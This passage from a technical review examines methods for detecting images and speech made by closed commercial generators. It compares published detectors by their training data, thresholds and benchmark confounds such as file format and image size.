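File formats cause the same trouble. *DIRE for Diffusion Generated Image Detection* (2023), an earlier method based on reconstruction errors, reported nearly perfect results. According to Cazenavette and colleagues, its released code saved data from real images as JPEG files and data from fakes as PNG files, and the detector had apparently learned to recognise JPEG compression. On their tests, where every file was a PNG, its average AUC was 0.493. In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) deliberately reproduced this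 kind of failure by training a detector on compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes. Compressing a fake then lowered its score by an average of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they randomly compressed both photographs and fakes during training, the drop was 0.03.

SynRIS has no real images from after 2021, as Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) note in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, a paper that shares two authors with *FakeInversion*. A detector could therefore do well on SynRIS and still misjudge pictures from newer phones.

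### Scores on open and closed generators

The table gives AUCs on the matched benchmark. CNNDet is an older detector, a convolutional network that takes only the image as input. The first three columns of scores are for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images. The last column is for a version of FakeInversion trained on images from ProGAN, a much older generator that does not use diffusion. This version still used Stable Diffusion for the inversion.

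| Generator | Access | FakeInversion | CNNDet | UFD | FakeInversion, ProGAN-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | closed | 0.747 | 0.680 | 0.776 | 0.854 |
| DALL-E 3 | closed | 0.759 | 0.716 | 0.480 | 0.642 |
| Midjourney v5/6 | closed | 0.664 | 0.630 | 0.592 | 0.750 |
| Imagen | closed | 0.807 | 0.714 | 0.575 | 0.776 |
| **Mean, closed** | | **0.744** | **0.685** | **0.606** | **0.756** |
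| SDXL-DPO | open | 0.881 | 0.843 | 0.702 | 0.841 |
| Segmind Vega | open | 0.811 | 0.742 | 0.623 | 0.823 |
| SDXL | open | 0.807 | 0.814 | 0.663 | 0.764 |
| SSD-1B | open | 0.794 | 0.726 | 0.628 | 0.827 |
| Stable Cascade | open | 0.749 | 0.705 | 0.682 | 0.882 |
| Kandinsky 3 | open | 0.743 | 0.659 | 0.637 | 0.845 |
| PixArt-α | open | 0.730 | 0.627 | 0.647 | 0.854 |
| SegMoE | open | 0.713 | 0.663 | 0.620 | 0.796 |
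| Würstchen 2 | open | 0.705 | 0.610 | 0.697 | 0.792 |
| Kandinsky 2 | open | 0.699 | 0.600 | 0.562 | 0.758 |
| Playground 2.5 | open | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.587 | 0.778 |
| **Mean, open** | | **0.751** | **0.688** | **0.641** | **0.815** |

FakeInversion, which was trained on Stable Diffusion, did about as well on the closed generators as on the open ones, and so did CNNDet, so being closed did not in itself make a generator harder to detect. Lineage seems to have mattered more. Both detectors' four best scores on open generators were for SDXL, Stable Diffusion's successor, and three models derived from it. But Imagen, which comes from a different company, scored as high as SDXL, so a high score doesn't require a common ancestor.

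FakeInversion's scores are low for practical use. Its equal error rate was 39% on Midjourney and about 30% on DALL-E 3, where it wrongly flagged about three in ten real pictures. Even these rates require a threshold set with labelled images from the closed generator.

The scores also date from 2024, and the closed generators have since been replaced. *DailyBench* (2026) uses newer closed models, Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 2. The 2024 scores don't measure how well detectors trained on open models perform on these newer systems. Cazenavette and colleagues warned that their method might not transfer to text-to-image generators that do not use diffusion.

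### How much the inversion contributed

The experiment used Stable Diffusion both to supply the training images and to perform the inversion, and the results suggest that the inversion was more valuable. When the team trained the same network on Stable Diffusion images without the inversion's noise map and reconstruction, its mean AUC on the four closed generators was 0.63, compared with 0.74 for the full method. With ProGAN as the training source, the mean was 0.44 without the inversion and 0.76 with it. A detector that had never trained on a diffusion model's output could therefore recognise some of it when Stable Diffusion performed the inversion.

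FakeInversion's advantage over a well-tuned ordinary classifier is smaller. The best of these, CNNDet, averaged 0.69 on the closed generators when trained on the same Stable Diffusion data, about 0.06 below FakeInversion. Inversion also takes a lot of computing, since every training image has to pass through Stable Diffusion in both directions.

The team also tested a version that received only the difference between the image and its reconstruction, as DIRE does. Its mean score on the closed generators was 0.65, but this figure should be treated with caution. The version's scores on all four closed generators are identical to three decimals under both training sets, so one of the two columns may be a copying error. The full method's scores on several open generators also differ between the main results and the ablation (0.807 and 0.884 for SDXL), although its scores on the closed generators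 match.

### Matching the training images too

SynRIS matched real images to fakes only in the test set. The training set combined fakes that users had made from their own prompts with unrelated LAION pictures, so the classifier could still learn differences in subject and style. Guillaro and colleagues removed this shortcut by conditioning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a real photograph to generate each fake, which kept the photograph's content and added the generator's traces. They then added versions in which Stable Diffusion had repainted an object or the background.

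FakeInversion's comparison of training sets uses the same network throughout and includes four closed generators. Each cell gives the AUC, then the accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Fakes in the training set | Midjourney | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Adobe Firefly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from captions of the real photographs | 0.969 / 57% | 0.787 / 50% | 0.988 / 57% | 0.913 / 51% |
| Generated from the photographs themselves | 0.999 / 97% | 0.904 / 58% | 0.989 / 76% | 0.994 / 90% |
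| The same, with repainted versions | 1.000 / 100% | 0.997 / 96% | 0.999 / 98% | 1.000 / 100% |

Matching by caption gave a nearly perfect ranking on DALL-E 3, but accuracy was barely above chance because the threshold was in the wrong place. With closer matching and repainting, the standard threshold worked on services not used in training. This is the more useful improvement for anyone without samples from the closed generator.

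These scores are not comparable with FakeInversion's because Guillaro and colleagues used a larger pretrained network, avoided shrinking the images (which can erase faint traces), and tested on fakes made from descriptions of real photographs. Both projects used a single open model family as the source of fakes, and the later results show that this approach can score higher than it did in FakeInversion.

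### Masking an image and letting a surrogate fill it in

Neither project used any closed output for training. In *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?*, Bai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use a small amount to address a narrower question, whether a particular generator made a given image. They hide part of the image, have a generator fill the gap several times, and measure how closely the results match the hidden part. A generator should restore its own images better than it restores photographs, because its own images reflect what it tends to produce.

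If the closed service accepts masked images, an auditor can run the test through its interface. If it only generates images from scratch, Bai and colleagues substitute Stable Diffusion and tune it to imitate the target, using fewer than 1,000 images from the service and less than two hours on a graphics processor. They tune it with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *D&R* applies a similar idea to text, shuffling a passage and using a language model to restore it.

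The team measured the benefit of tuning on Guided Diffusion, an open-weight generator, which let them compare the surrogate with the real thing.

| Model that fills the gap | AUC | Real images wrongly flagged when the test catches 95% of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, untuned | 0.878 | 47.9% |
| Stable Diffusion, tuned on the target's images | 0.942 | 23.6% |
| Guided Diffusion itself | 0.972 | 10.8% |

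Tuning closed about two-thirds of the gap between a generic proxy and the target model. That is a large improvement from so few images, although the result comes from one generator. The choice of measure was just as important. These figures use a pixel-by-pixel comparison, and with a structural similarity index instead, the tuned surrogate's AUC fell to 0.56.

Across eight test sets, the method's mean average precision was 86.6%, 4.3 points above the best rival. The rivals were older classifiers trained on images from GANs, the family that includes ProGAN, so the comparison favours a method with access to the target's output. Also, none of the eight sets clearly comes from a closed generator. Seven contain images from Guided Diffusion, GLIDE and early latent diffusion models, all of which have downloadable weights. The eighth is labelled "DALL-E", but Bai and colleagues follow an earlier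 benchmark, and Cazenavette and colleagues list that benchmark's DALL-E images as coming from Craiyon, an open imitation of DALL-E. On that set the method scored 76.0%, slightly below the best rival's 77.1%.

Bai and colleagues built a test set of DALL-E 3 images paired with real ones, and report that people identified the images correctly 72% of the time. They say existing detectors do much worse on this set than on older benchmarks, but they give no score for their own detector on it. The evidence for tuning a surrogate to a closed service therefore comes from experiments with open models.

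Tuning a surrogate on samples from a real service would also raise a contractual problem that FakeInversion avoids. OpenAI's exception for classifiers may not cover a surrogate, because a surrogate is an image generator and OpenAI could plausibly call it a competing model. The auditor would probably also have to collect new samples and repeat the tuning whenever the service changed its model.

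## Training on thousands of open generators: Community Forensics

FakeInversion took its training fakes from a single generator, which is risky because that generator may not resemble the target. In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) reduced this risk by training detectors on images from thousands of open generators. They hypothesized that detectors fail on unfamiliar generators largely because the training data cover too few generators.

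### How they collected 4,803 models

Most of the collection comes from Hugging Face, a website where hobbyists and companies share models. Thousands of the image generators there run on the same programming library, so a single script could download each model, read its settings and sample from it. Park and Owens started with the most downloaded models and collected about 400 images from each of 4,763 models, or 1.9 million in all. They kept the number per model low because more images from the same model added little.

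The 4,763 models are less varied than their number suggests. All appear to be latent diffusion models, and many are versions of Stable Diffusion adapted to a particular style or subject. Community Forensics therefore adds 19 hand-picked models, with an average of about 40,000 images from each. The 19 are 12 GANs, three diffusion models that work directly on pixels, three more latent diffusion models and one autoregressive model, which produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. The training set also includes an equal number of real images from public collections.

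The remaining 21 models supplied only test images. Ten are open, and several of those are close relatives of models in the training set. The other 11 are commercial. Nine of these are closed: DALL-E 2 and 3, Midjourney v5 and v6, Adobe's Firefly Image 2 and 3, Ideogram v1 and v2, and Google's Imagen 3. The other two, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-schnell, have open weights.

Park and Owens saved nearly all the generated images as PNG files and left real images in their original formats, so the detector could have learned to separate them by file format, as DIRE did. They guarded against this by randomly compressing, resizing, cropping and rotating images during training.

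### More models or more images

To separate the effect of the number of models from that of the number of images, Park and Owens trained detectors on 100,000 images from between 3 and 3,333 of the downloaded models, with ten random selections at each setting. With 3,333 models, each contributed at most 30 images. Detection still improved steadily as the number of models rose, although the gains began to shrink beyond about 1,000. Detection improved most on GANs and pixel-based diffusion models, even though these detectors were trained only on images from latent diffusion models.

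Surprisingly, adding another variant of Stable Diffusion to the training data can help a detector recognise images from a GAN. Park and Owens suggest that each model contributes its own subject matter, image processing and small architectural changes. With a thousand such combinations in the training data, relying on the quirks of any one does little to improve the detector's accuracy.

Community Forensics also compared training on 1,000 randomly chosen models with training on 10 popular ones, at several training set sizes. The 1,000 models gave better results at every size, and adding images beyond about 27,000 brought little improvement. The popular models may also resemble one another more than the random ones do, so the number of models may not explain the whole difference, but the result agrees with the first experiment.

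The experiment most relevant to closed generators tested detectors only on the 11 commercial models. A detector trained on images from the 19 hand-picked models did about as well as one trained on images from the 4,763 downloaded models, even though it had fewer than half as many training images. Training on both sets worked better than training on either alone. For someone with a limited budget, a few generators of different kinds therefore look like a better choice than thousands of Stable Diffusion variants.

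Park and Owens also looked for each commercial image's nearest neighbours in the detector's internal representation. Excluding the images that were closest to real ones, most were closest to images from latent diffusion models or GANs. This is only weak evidence of how the services work, because the method can match an image only to generator types in the training set, and a recent commercial service is unlikely to use a GAN.

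Park and Owens found that it made only a marginal difference whether the real images in the training set were the ones whose captions had served as prompts for the fakes. This appears to conflict with the work on matched training images, and they conclude that close matching may matter less when the dataset is large enough. But they compared collections of ordinary images with one another, which tests a weaker form of matching than that of Guillaro and colleagues, who generated each fake from a particular photograph.

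### Good ranking, misplaced threshold

The table gives results on all 21 held-out models. UFD is the CLIP-based detector that FakeInversion used as a comparison. RED140 and GenImage are earlier collections of generated images.

| Training data | Generators | Mean average precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN (UFD) | 1 | 0.592 | 54.0% |
| RED140 | 140 | 0.764 | 56.2% |
| GenImage | 8 | 0.912 | 81.8% |
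| Community Forensics, 224-pixel input | 4,782 | 0.971 | 86.1% |
| Community Forensics, 384-pixel input | 4,782 | 0.987 | 89.2% |

Training on GenImage's eight generators worked much better than training on RED140's 140, so the number of generators alone does not determine performance. GenImage has ten times as many images, and its generators include Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Because Midjourney is closed and also appears in the test, GenImage's score does not show what open training data alone can achieve.

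The best detector ranked images almost perfectly but still misclassified 10.8% of them. Park and Owens calculate average precision separately for each generator and then take the mean. A detector can therefore score high even if no single threshold suits every generator, and a fixed threshold can still miss many of one service's fakes.

Ranking therefore transfers to unfamiliar generators better than the threshold does. More varied training data can help with placing the threshold. In the comparison between training on 1,000 random models and on 10 popular ones, the gap in accuracy was noticeably wider than the gap in average precision, and Park and Owens suggest that variety may be crucial for this.

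Park and Owens acknowledge that most of their data comes from diffusion models, especially relatives of Stable Diffusion. They write that error rates "are still too high for many critical applications" and advise against directly using detectors trained on the dataset in the real world, where a mistake could mean accusing an artist of faking an image.

*Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (Qin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test that supports this. On an older benchmark, Synthbuster, the released detector wrongly flagged 15.4% of real photographs, caught 94% of fakes from five open-weight generators on average, and caught 83% of fakes from four closed ones. The open-weight generators were GLIDE, which is in the training set, and four versions of Stable Diffusion, so the 94% is not a held-out result. A different threshold would not fix both problems,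 since a higher one would reduce the false alarms but miss even more of the closed generators' images.

### When more generators make detection harder

Qin and colleagues argue that adding generators helps a detector at first and then starts to hurt it. Their explanation begins with the spread of the features, the numbers by which a detector represents an image. If *X* is the features of a generated image and *G* the generator that made it, then:

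Var(*X*) = E[Var(*X* | *G*)] + Var(E[*X* | *G*])

The first term is the average spread within a generator, and the second is the spread between the generators' averages. A more varied set of generators increases the second term but leaves the real images unchanged, so the fakes spread out and begin to overlap with the real ones.

Qin and colleagues tested this on mixtures of one to eight generators, with the total number of images fixed, and on a mixture of thousands. Accuracy and a measure of separation between the two classes fell as the mixture became more varied. They appear to have tested on images from the same generators as the training images. If so, the drop shows that varied mixtures are harder to learn, not that detectors trained on them transfer less well.

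Park and Owens's retraining of older detectors is stronger evidence. UFD keeps its CLIP encoder frozen, so training changes only the classifier on top. UFD averaged 77.3% accuracy on four benchmarks when trained on ProGAN alone, but 59.8% when trained on the thousands of generators in Community Forensics. Swin-T, an ordinary image-recognition network, reached 89.7% when trained on the same varied data. The harm from varied data therefore seems to depend on the detector. Park and Owens also found that freezing the encoder consistently lowered performance.

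GAPL, the method that Qin and colleagues propose, tries to keep the benefit of variety while limiting the spread. It has two stages:

1. With CLIP frozen, they train a small network on 2,000 images each from ProGAN, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Midjourney, plus as many real images. From its features they extract 64 prototypes, which are the main directions in which the real and generated images vary.
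2. They then fine-tune CLIP with LoRA on 550,000 images from Community Forensics. The detector has to describe every image as a weighted mixture of the 64 prototypes before classifying it, which puts a ceiling on how far the features can spread.

GAPL averaged 90.4% accuracy across six benchmarks, compared with 86.9% for the Community Forensics detector. Its advantage is doubtful on Park and Owens's test set. Qin and colleagues report 89.4% there for GAPL and 86.8% for the Community Forensics detector, but Park and Owens had already reported 89.2% for their detector's higher-resolution version, which also had better average precision than GAPL.

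The prototypes seem to help mainly with the threshold. On four benchmarks, fine-tuning with LoRA alone gave an average precision of 0.979 and an accuracy of 88.5%. Adding the prototypes raised average precision by only 0.01 but accuracy by seven points, to 95.5%.

Qin and colleagues' scores for individual generators also show that the two FLUX models don't inflate the commercial average. GAPL's accuracy averaged 87.7% on FLUX, 87.6% on the nine closed generators and 91.4% on the ten other open models. Midjourney isn't a fair test because GAPL's prototypes are based partly on its images, but leaving out both Midjourney versions barely changes the average for closed generators.

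The results on Synthbuster are less favorable. The table shows the share of fakes each detector caught and its false positive rate. The last row shows the detector that Guillaro and colleagues trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1 alone, using fakes closely matched to real photographs.

| Detector | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Firefly | Midjourney v5 | Real photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Forensics | 83.9% | 76.1% | 93.1% | 80.6% | 15.4% |
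| GAPL | 94.0% | 60.1% | 94.3% | 92.0% | 10.0% |
| Matched Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 99.2% | 98.9% | 1.5% |

On this benchmark, training on carefully matched fakes from one generator beat training on fakes from thousands. The order is reversed on the nine closed generators in Park and Owens's test set, where the matched detector reaches 80.7% accuracy and GAPL reaches 87.6%. The two benchmarks differ in their real images as well as their fakes, so it is hard to tell why the results differ. This evidence does not show that either approach is better in general, and a laboratory could combine them by generating matched fakes with many open models.

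Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Pattern and Content Bias*, found a case in which adding similar generators to the training data hurt detection of other kinds. They trained a CLIP-based classifier on two GANs, then three, then four. With each addition it became better at recognising GANs, but its performance on diffusion models dropped significantly. They attribute this to overfitting, as the classifier learned features specific to GANs instead of traits that all generated images share.

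Park and Owens observed the opposite, as their detector got better at detecting GAN images when they added latent diffusion models to its training data. The two experiments differ in scale and in the type of detector. The hobbyists' models may also vary more in content and processing than four research GANs do, which would give a detector less opportunity to overfit. In a separate experiment with their own method, Zhang and colleagues found that training on two different generators worked noticeably better than training on one. The best pair was Stable Diffusion 1.4 and VQDM, another open diffusion model.

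That method adds a second network that tries to identify which generator made an image, and trains the detector to discard the features that reveal the generator. It didn't solve the threshold problem. Trained on the same pair, the detector reached an average precision of 0.959 on Midjourney, the only closed generator in the test, but at a threshold of 0.5 it correctly classified only 72.5% of the Midjourney images and their real counterparts.

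### The same approach for speech

Detectors of synthetic speech can fail just as badly on unfamiliar generators. In *DiffSSD*, Bhagtani, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on a standard 2019 dataset, where its equal error rate was 0.3%. On speech from newer open and commercial generators, the rate was 48.5%, about the same as guessing.

Huang, Mao and Qian (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, examined whether more varied training data improves detection. They trained detectors on between 1 and 16 speech generators, with up to 40,000 clips from each, and tested them on ten other datasets. The best overall result came from using all 16 generators with only 2,500 clips each, for a total of 40,000 clips, the same as the maximum from a single generator.

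Their measurements also support Park and Owens's suggestion about thresholds. Adding generators strongly improved accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5, but had a less consistent effect on the equal error rate, which doesn't depend on a preset threshold. Adding more sources of real speech lowered the equal error rate but sometimes reduced accuracy. Detector builders therefore have reason to vary the real recordings as well as the generators.

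Simply pooling datasets lets the largest ones dominate training. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues treat each combination of a generator and a source of recordings as a separate group. For a group with *n* clips, they set the weight that determines how often training draws on it as:

*w* = min(*n*, *N*)^(1/τ)

In their best setting, the cap *N* was 2,500 and τ was 5. A group of 100,000 clips then gets a weight of 4.8 and a group of 100 clips a weight of 2.5, so training draws on the larger group only about twice as often, although it is a thousand times the size. A simpler version, which discards clips above a cap, had an average equal error rate of 2.77% with 200 hours of speech, lower than the 3.29% with the full 6,400 hours and no balancing.

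Huang and colleagues assembled about 12,000 hours of speech from 17 public datasets and seven recent open generators for their final detectors. They tested these detectors on nine commercial services, using 2,500 English and 2,500 Chinese clips from each. They compared them with a detector by Ge and colleagues, which has about 2 billion weights and was trained on 74,000 hours without the balancing that Huang and colleagues used.

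| Service | Ge and colleagues | Balanced, 300M weights | Balanced, 1B weights | 1B, English only | 1B, Chinese only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Microsoft | 85.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| OpenAI | 99.2% | 98.0% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 99.7% |
| Alibaba | 96.1% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Baidu | 99.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
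| iFlytek | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| MiniMax | 76.5% | 90.5% | 91.9% | 87.7% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3 | 39.9% | 55.9% | 87.3% | 76.4% | 98.2% |
| ElevenLabs | 81.9% | 92.1% | 86.3% | 82.6% | 90.0% |
| **Mean** | **86.3%** | **92.8%** | **96.0%** | **93.8%** | **98.2%** |

The 96% average covers large differences between services. Six were nearly always detectable, while ElevenLabs, MiniMax and Qwen3 remained hard to detect, especially in English. The larger balanced detector was much better than the smaller one on Qwen3 but worse on ElevenLabs, so using a larger detector does not reliably help with the hard services.

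All the clips in this test were synthetic, so the percentages are detection rates. A detector that called everything fake would score 100%. The billion-weight detector doesn't do that, since its accuracy averaged 97.4% on eight public datasets. But Huang and colleagues did not pair the commercial clips with comparable real recordings, so the results don't show the false alarm rate.

### Commercial speech in the training pool

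The detectors were probably trained on audio from some of the services. Their training pool includes DiffSSD, whose training portion has 2,000 ElevenLabs clips. Huang and colleagues list seven DiffSSD generators in their pool, the same number as in that training portion. Bhagtani and colleagues also report that two other datasets in the pool, FoR and TIMIT-TTS, include speech from commercial synthesisers.

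The largest contributor to the pool is *SpeechFake* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a dataset built with 30 open tools and 10 commercial services. *SpeechFake* sets the commercial clips aside as a separate test, and the pool appears to leave them out, since it lists only 33 generators from the dataset. However, the multilingual part of *SpeechFake* relies heavily on EdgeTTS, a free tool that gets its voices from Microsoft's online service. The pool lists several languages for *SpeechFake*, so it probably includes that part. If so, the Microsoft test, where the result was near-perfect, partly used voices familiar from training, which might explain why the balanced detectors did so much better on it than Ge and colleagues' detector.

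The commercial test therefore doesn't cleanly measure transfer from open generators to closed ones. Qwen3 and MiniMax are more convincing as held-out services because neither is among the pool's named generators, although some of the pool's datasets don't identify their generators. The ElevenLabs result is more worrying. DiffSSD's clips from the service date from around the end of 2023, and the billion-weight detector still missed 17% of the English clips that Huang and colleagues made with a later version.

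## Using only the decoder of an open image generator

Many of the models in Community Forensics are versions of Stable Diffusion, so they probably turn latents into pixels in much the same way. If the artifacts that a detector uses come from that last step, a proxy has to resemble the closed generator only in that step. A researcher could then ignore the rest of the model, pass real photographs through an open decoder, and use the results as fakes. Researchers have tried similar methods on music and video.

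### From a resizing flaw to aligned datasets

*Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (Rajan, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) starts from a flaw in a strong earlier detector by Corvi and colleagues. The fake images used to train it were all 256 by 256 pixels, while many of the real ones were larger. Training resized a random crop of each image to 256 pixels. This enlarged the fakes but often shrank the real images, so the detector learned to treat shrinking as a sign that an image was real. When Rajan and colleagues shrank some Stable Diffusion images, the detector's fakeness scores for them fell sharply.

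To fix this, they made each fake from a real image. They passed 179,257 real images through the autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) of an early latent diffusion model, without running the denoising network, and trained a classifier to separate the originals from the reconstructions. Making the fakes this way took about a tenth of the computation of the usual method.

Midjourney was the only closed generator in the test. Corvi's detector caught 96.9% of 3,000 Midjourney images, and the two versions of the new detector caught 98.5% and 99.4%. After random compression, blurring, resizing and colour changes, these rates fell to 50.5%, 70.7% and 72.4%, respectively. The new method also needed less training data. When trained on 1,000 real images and 1,000 fakes, it caught 83% of fakes from all the test generators at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 47% for Corvi's.

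Rajan and colleagues then replaced the photographs with abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs. The network had been pretrained on photographs, but they trained it as a detector only on these patterns and their reconstructions. It still detected 98.6% of the Midjourney images. It also misclassified 15% of real images as generated, so the content of the training set affects the false alarm rate.

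Guillaro and colleagues, whose matched training images did well on closed generators, worked on the same problem at about the same time. Their method, B-Free, adds the denoising steps back by giving a photograph and an empty mask to Stable Diffusion 2.1's inpainting model, which normally fills in a masked part of a picture. The regenerated picture has traces at lower spatial frequencies than those left by the decoder alone. B-Free also makes repainted versions that swap an object for another of the same or a different kind. Restoring the original background in a copy of each version brings the total to six fakes for each of 51,517 photographs.

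In their comparison of training sets, full regeneration helped mainly when combined with repainting. Without repainting, decoder-only reconstructions gave an average accuracy of 80.7% across ten test sets and full regeneration gave 81.4%, so the denoising steps added almost nothing by themselves. With repainted objects in the training set, accuracy was 83.9% for decoder-only reconstructions and 92.2% for full regeneration.

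### Sorting generators by their last stage

In *Exploiting the Final Component of Generator Architectures for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how effective a detector based only on a generator's last stage could be. They sorted 21 generators by the component that produces the final pixels.

| Last stage | What it receives | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| VAE decoder (from "variational autoencoder") | A latent made of continuous numbers | Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1-dev, HiDream, CogView4 |
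| VQ de-tokenizer (from "vector quantisation") | A grid of tokens, each chosen from a fixed codebook | Emu3, JanusPro, LlamaGen, Infinity |
| Diffusion denoiser | A noisy or low-resolution image, or continuous tokens | DALL-E 2, GLIDE, PixelFlow |
| Single-stage generator | Random noise | GigaGAN, JetFormer |

The grouping does not follow the usual model families. MAR, for instance, predicts pieces of an image autoregressively but ends with a denoiser, so it belongs with the diffusion denoisers rather than with Emu3. Some placements are debatable. Liu and colleagues state that Black Forest Labs' own code for FLUX.1-dev generates directly in pixels, which is hard to reconcile with Rajan and colleagues' description of a 16-channel latent space.

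Liu and colleagues could cite the line of code that runs the last stage of an open generator, but outsiders studying a closed one depend on what the company has disclosed. OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 2 describes two diffusion models that enlarge a 64-pixel image to 256 and then 1,024 pixels. Adobe and Midjourney have published nothing comparable, so Liu and colleagues treat the last stage of Firefly and Midjourney as unknown.

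They place DALL-E 3 among the denoisers that enlarge a small image in stages, while conceding that it has neither detailed documentation nor public code. However, OpenAI's technical report on DALL-E 3 describes this component in a short appendix. The company trained its own diffusion decoder on the latent space of the open VAE from the original latent diffusion work, then reduced it to two denoising steps. So DALL-E 3 does end in a denoiser, but it starts from a latent rather than a small image.

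OpenAI has released a decoder of this kind, the *Consistency Decoder*, as a free download. It works with Stable Diffusion's autoencoders, and its page refers readers to the DALL-E 3 report. The last stage of a closed generator can therefore be public, although outsiders can't confirm that the service runs the same version.

### How a photograph becomes a training fake

Liu and colleagues chose one open model to represent each of the first three groups: Stable Diffusion 2.1 for VAE decoders, JanusPro for VQ de-tokenizers and PixelFlow for denoisers. The procedure for each is short:

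1. Take a real photograph from the MS-COCO collection, which has about 118,000.
2. Convert it into the input that the last stage expects. A VAE's encoder compresses it into a latent. A VQ model's encoder does the same, then replaces each piece with an entry from the codebook. For a denoiser, the researcher adds random noise to the photograph.
3. Run the last stage to get an image back.
4. Label the photograph real and the reconstruction fake.
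5. Train a classifier on the two sets. Theirs is DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, with one extra layer.

Let *x* be a real photograph, *E* the conversion in step 2, *φ* the last stage, and *θ*(*x*) the probability the detector gives that *x* is real. Training minimises the loss

L(*θ*) = −E_x[ log *θ*(*x*) + log(1 − *θ*(*φ*(*E*(*x*)))) ]

where E_x is the average over photographs. The first term is small when the detector rates photographs as real, and the second when it rates their reconstructions as fake. A detector that gives a photograph 0.9 and its reconstruction 0.2 has a loss of 0.33 on that pair.

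The formula also shows why a detector can't reduce its loss by recognizing subject matter. A photograph of a dog and its reconstruction show the same dog, so a detector that responded only to dogs would give both the same probability *p*. Its loss would be −log *p* − log(1 − *p*), which has a minimum of about 1.39 at *p* = 0.5. To get a lower loss, the detector has to find something that the reconstruction changed.

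Some differences between a photograph and its reconstruction are not artifacts of generation. Rajan and colleagues found that reconstructions don't inherit the compression traces of photographs saved in the .webp format. Their detector learned to associate those traces with real images, and compressing a fake as .webp drastically lowered the score it received. Reconstructions are also slightly smoother than the originals. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) trained a similar detector on photographs and their reconstructions, and it flagged 29.8% of slightly blurred real photographs as fake. Adding blurred photographs, labelled as real, to the training set reduced that to 5.0%.

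Experiments conflict on whether a photograph and its reconstruction should appear in the same training batch. Rajan and colleagues got better results with this pairing, while Liu and colleagues report 97.2% accuracy with it and 99.2% without. Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that pairing makes training noisier, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments because it assumes that the two images change the detector's weights in similar directions. The images have opposite labels, so when they are nearly identical the two changes largely cancel, and pairing should make training less noisy.

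The procedure uses only the generator's decoder and a way of preparing the decoder's input. If a company has published neither, the researcher has to use an open component instead, which may not be similar enough to the company's own.

### Near-perfect scores on closed generators

Liu and colleagues trained one detector on each of the three full sets of reconstructions. For a fourth, they used a clustering method to pick 100 representative reconstructions from each set, then trained on those 300 fakes and 300 photographs. They report that this fourth detector averaged 98.83% accuracy on 22 test sets. The scores in their tables average 98.80% for it and 98.83% for the detector trained on the full Stable Diffusion set, so using the smaller training set barely reduced accuracy. The smaller set mainly saves training time, since the full sets must still be generated before clustering.

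The detectors also transferred between groups. The one trained through JanusPro's de-tokenizer was at least 97% accurate on every generator with a VAE decoder, and the one trained through PixelFlow's denoiser was more than 98% accurate on all but HiDream, where its accuracy was 89%. On satellite images from a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 2, the small detector's accuracy was between 98.6% and 99.6%. The JanusPro detector was less accurate on these images, falling to 87.5% on those of car dealerships. None of the named generators in the tests belongs to the single-stage group.

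Four of the 22 sets come from closed generators, and all four are part of Synthbuster, which dates from 2023. The table gives accuracy on these four sets. The first row is for the decoder-only detector from Guillaro and colleagues' comparison. The last row is for their finished detector, B-Free, and uses Liu and colleagues' measurements.

| Source of training fakes | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Firefly | Midjourney v5 |
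|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 decoder (Guillaro and colleagues) | 52.2% | 75.8% | 62.1% | 99.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 decoder (Liu and colleagues) | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| JanusPro de-tokenizer | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| PixelFlow denoiser | 99.4% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 100 samples from each of the three | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| B-Free | 93.3% | 96.2% | 98.9% | 98.7% |

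The first two rows differ by 47 points on DALL-E 2, even though both teams passed MS-COCO photographs through Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder and tested on Synthbuster. The pretrained model may explain part of the gap. Guillaro and colleagues used DINOv2, and when Liu and colleagues tried DINOv2 in place of DINOv3, accuracy fell noticeably while average precision hardly changed. A misplaced threshold would produce that pattern. But Guillaro and colleagues' detector also ranked DALL-E 2 images poorly, with an AUC of 0.81, so a misplaced threshold can't explain the whole gap.

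Image size is another possible confound. Synthbuster's real photographs are about 4,300 to 4,900 pixels wide and its fakes are much smaller, so, as Pandey points out, size alone would separate them. A detector that shrinks every image to a fixed size would shrink the photographs far more, making them look sharper. Guillaro and colleagues avoided this by analysing crops at the original resolution. Liu and colleagues do not mention matching the sizes.

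Their scores are also oddly uniform. The Stable Diffusion detector is exactly 99.70% accurate on nine test sets that share the same 1,000 photographs. Each set also contains 1,000 fakes, so the detector makes six errors per set, most likely by mistaking the same six photographs for fakes and catching every fake. It would be surprising if nine generators with such different last stages all left such clear traces, so the detector may be responding partly to something the photographs have in common.

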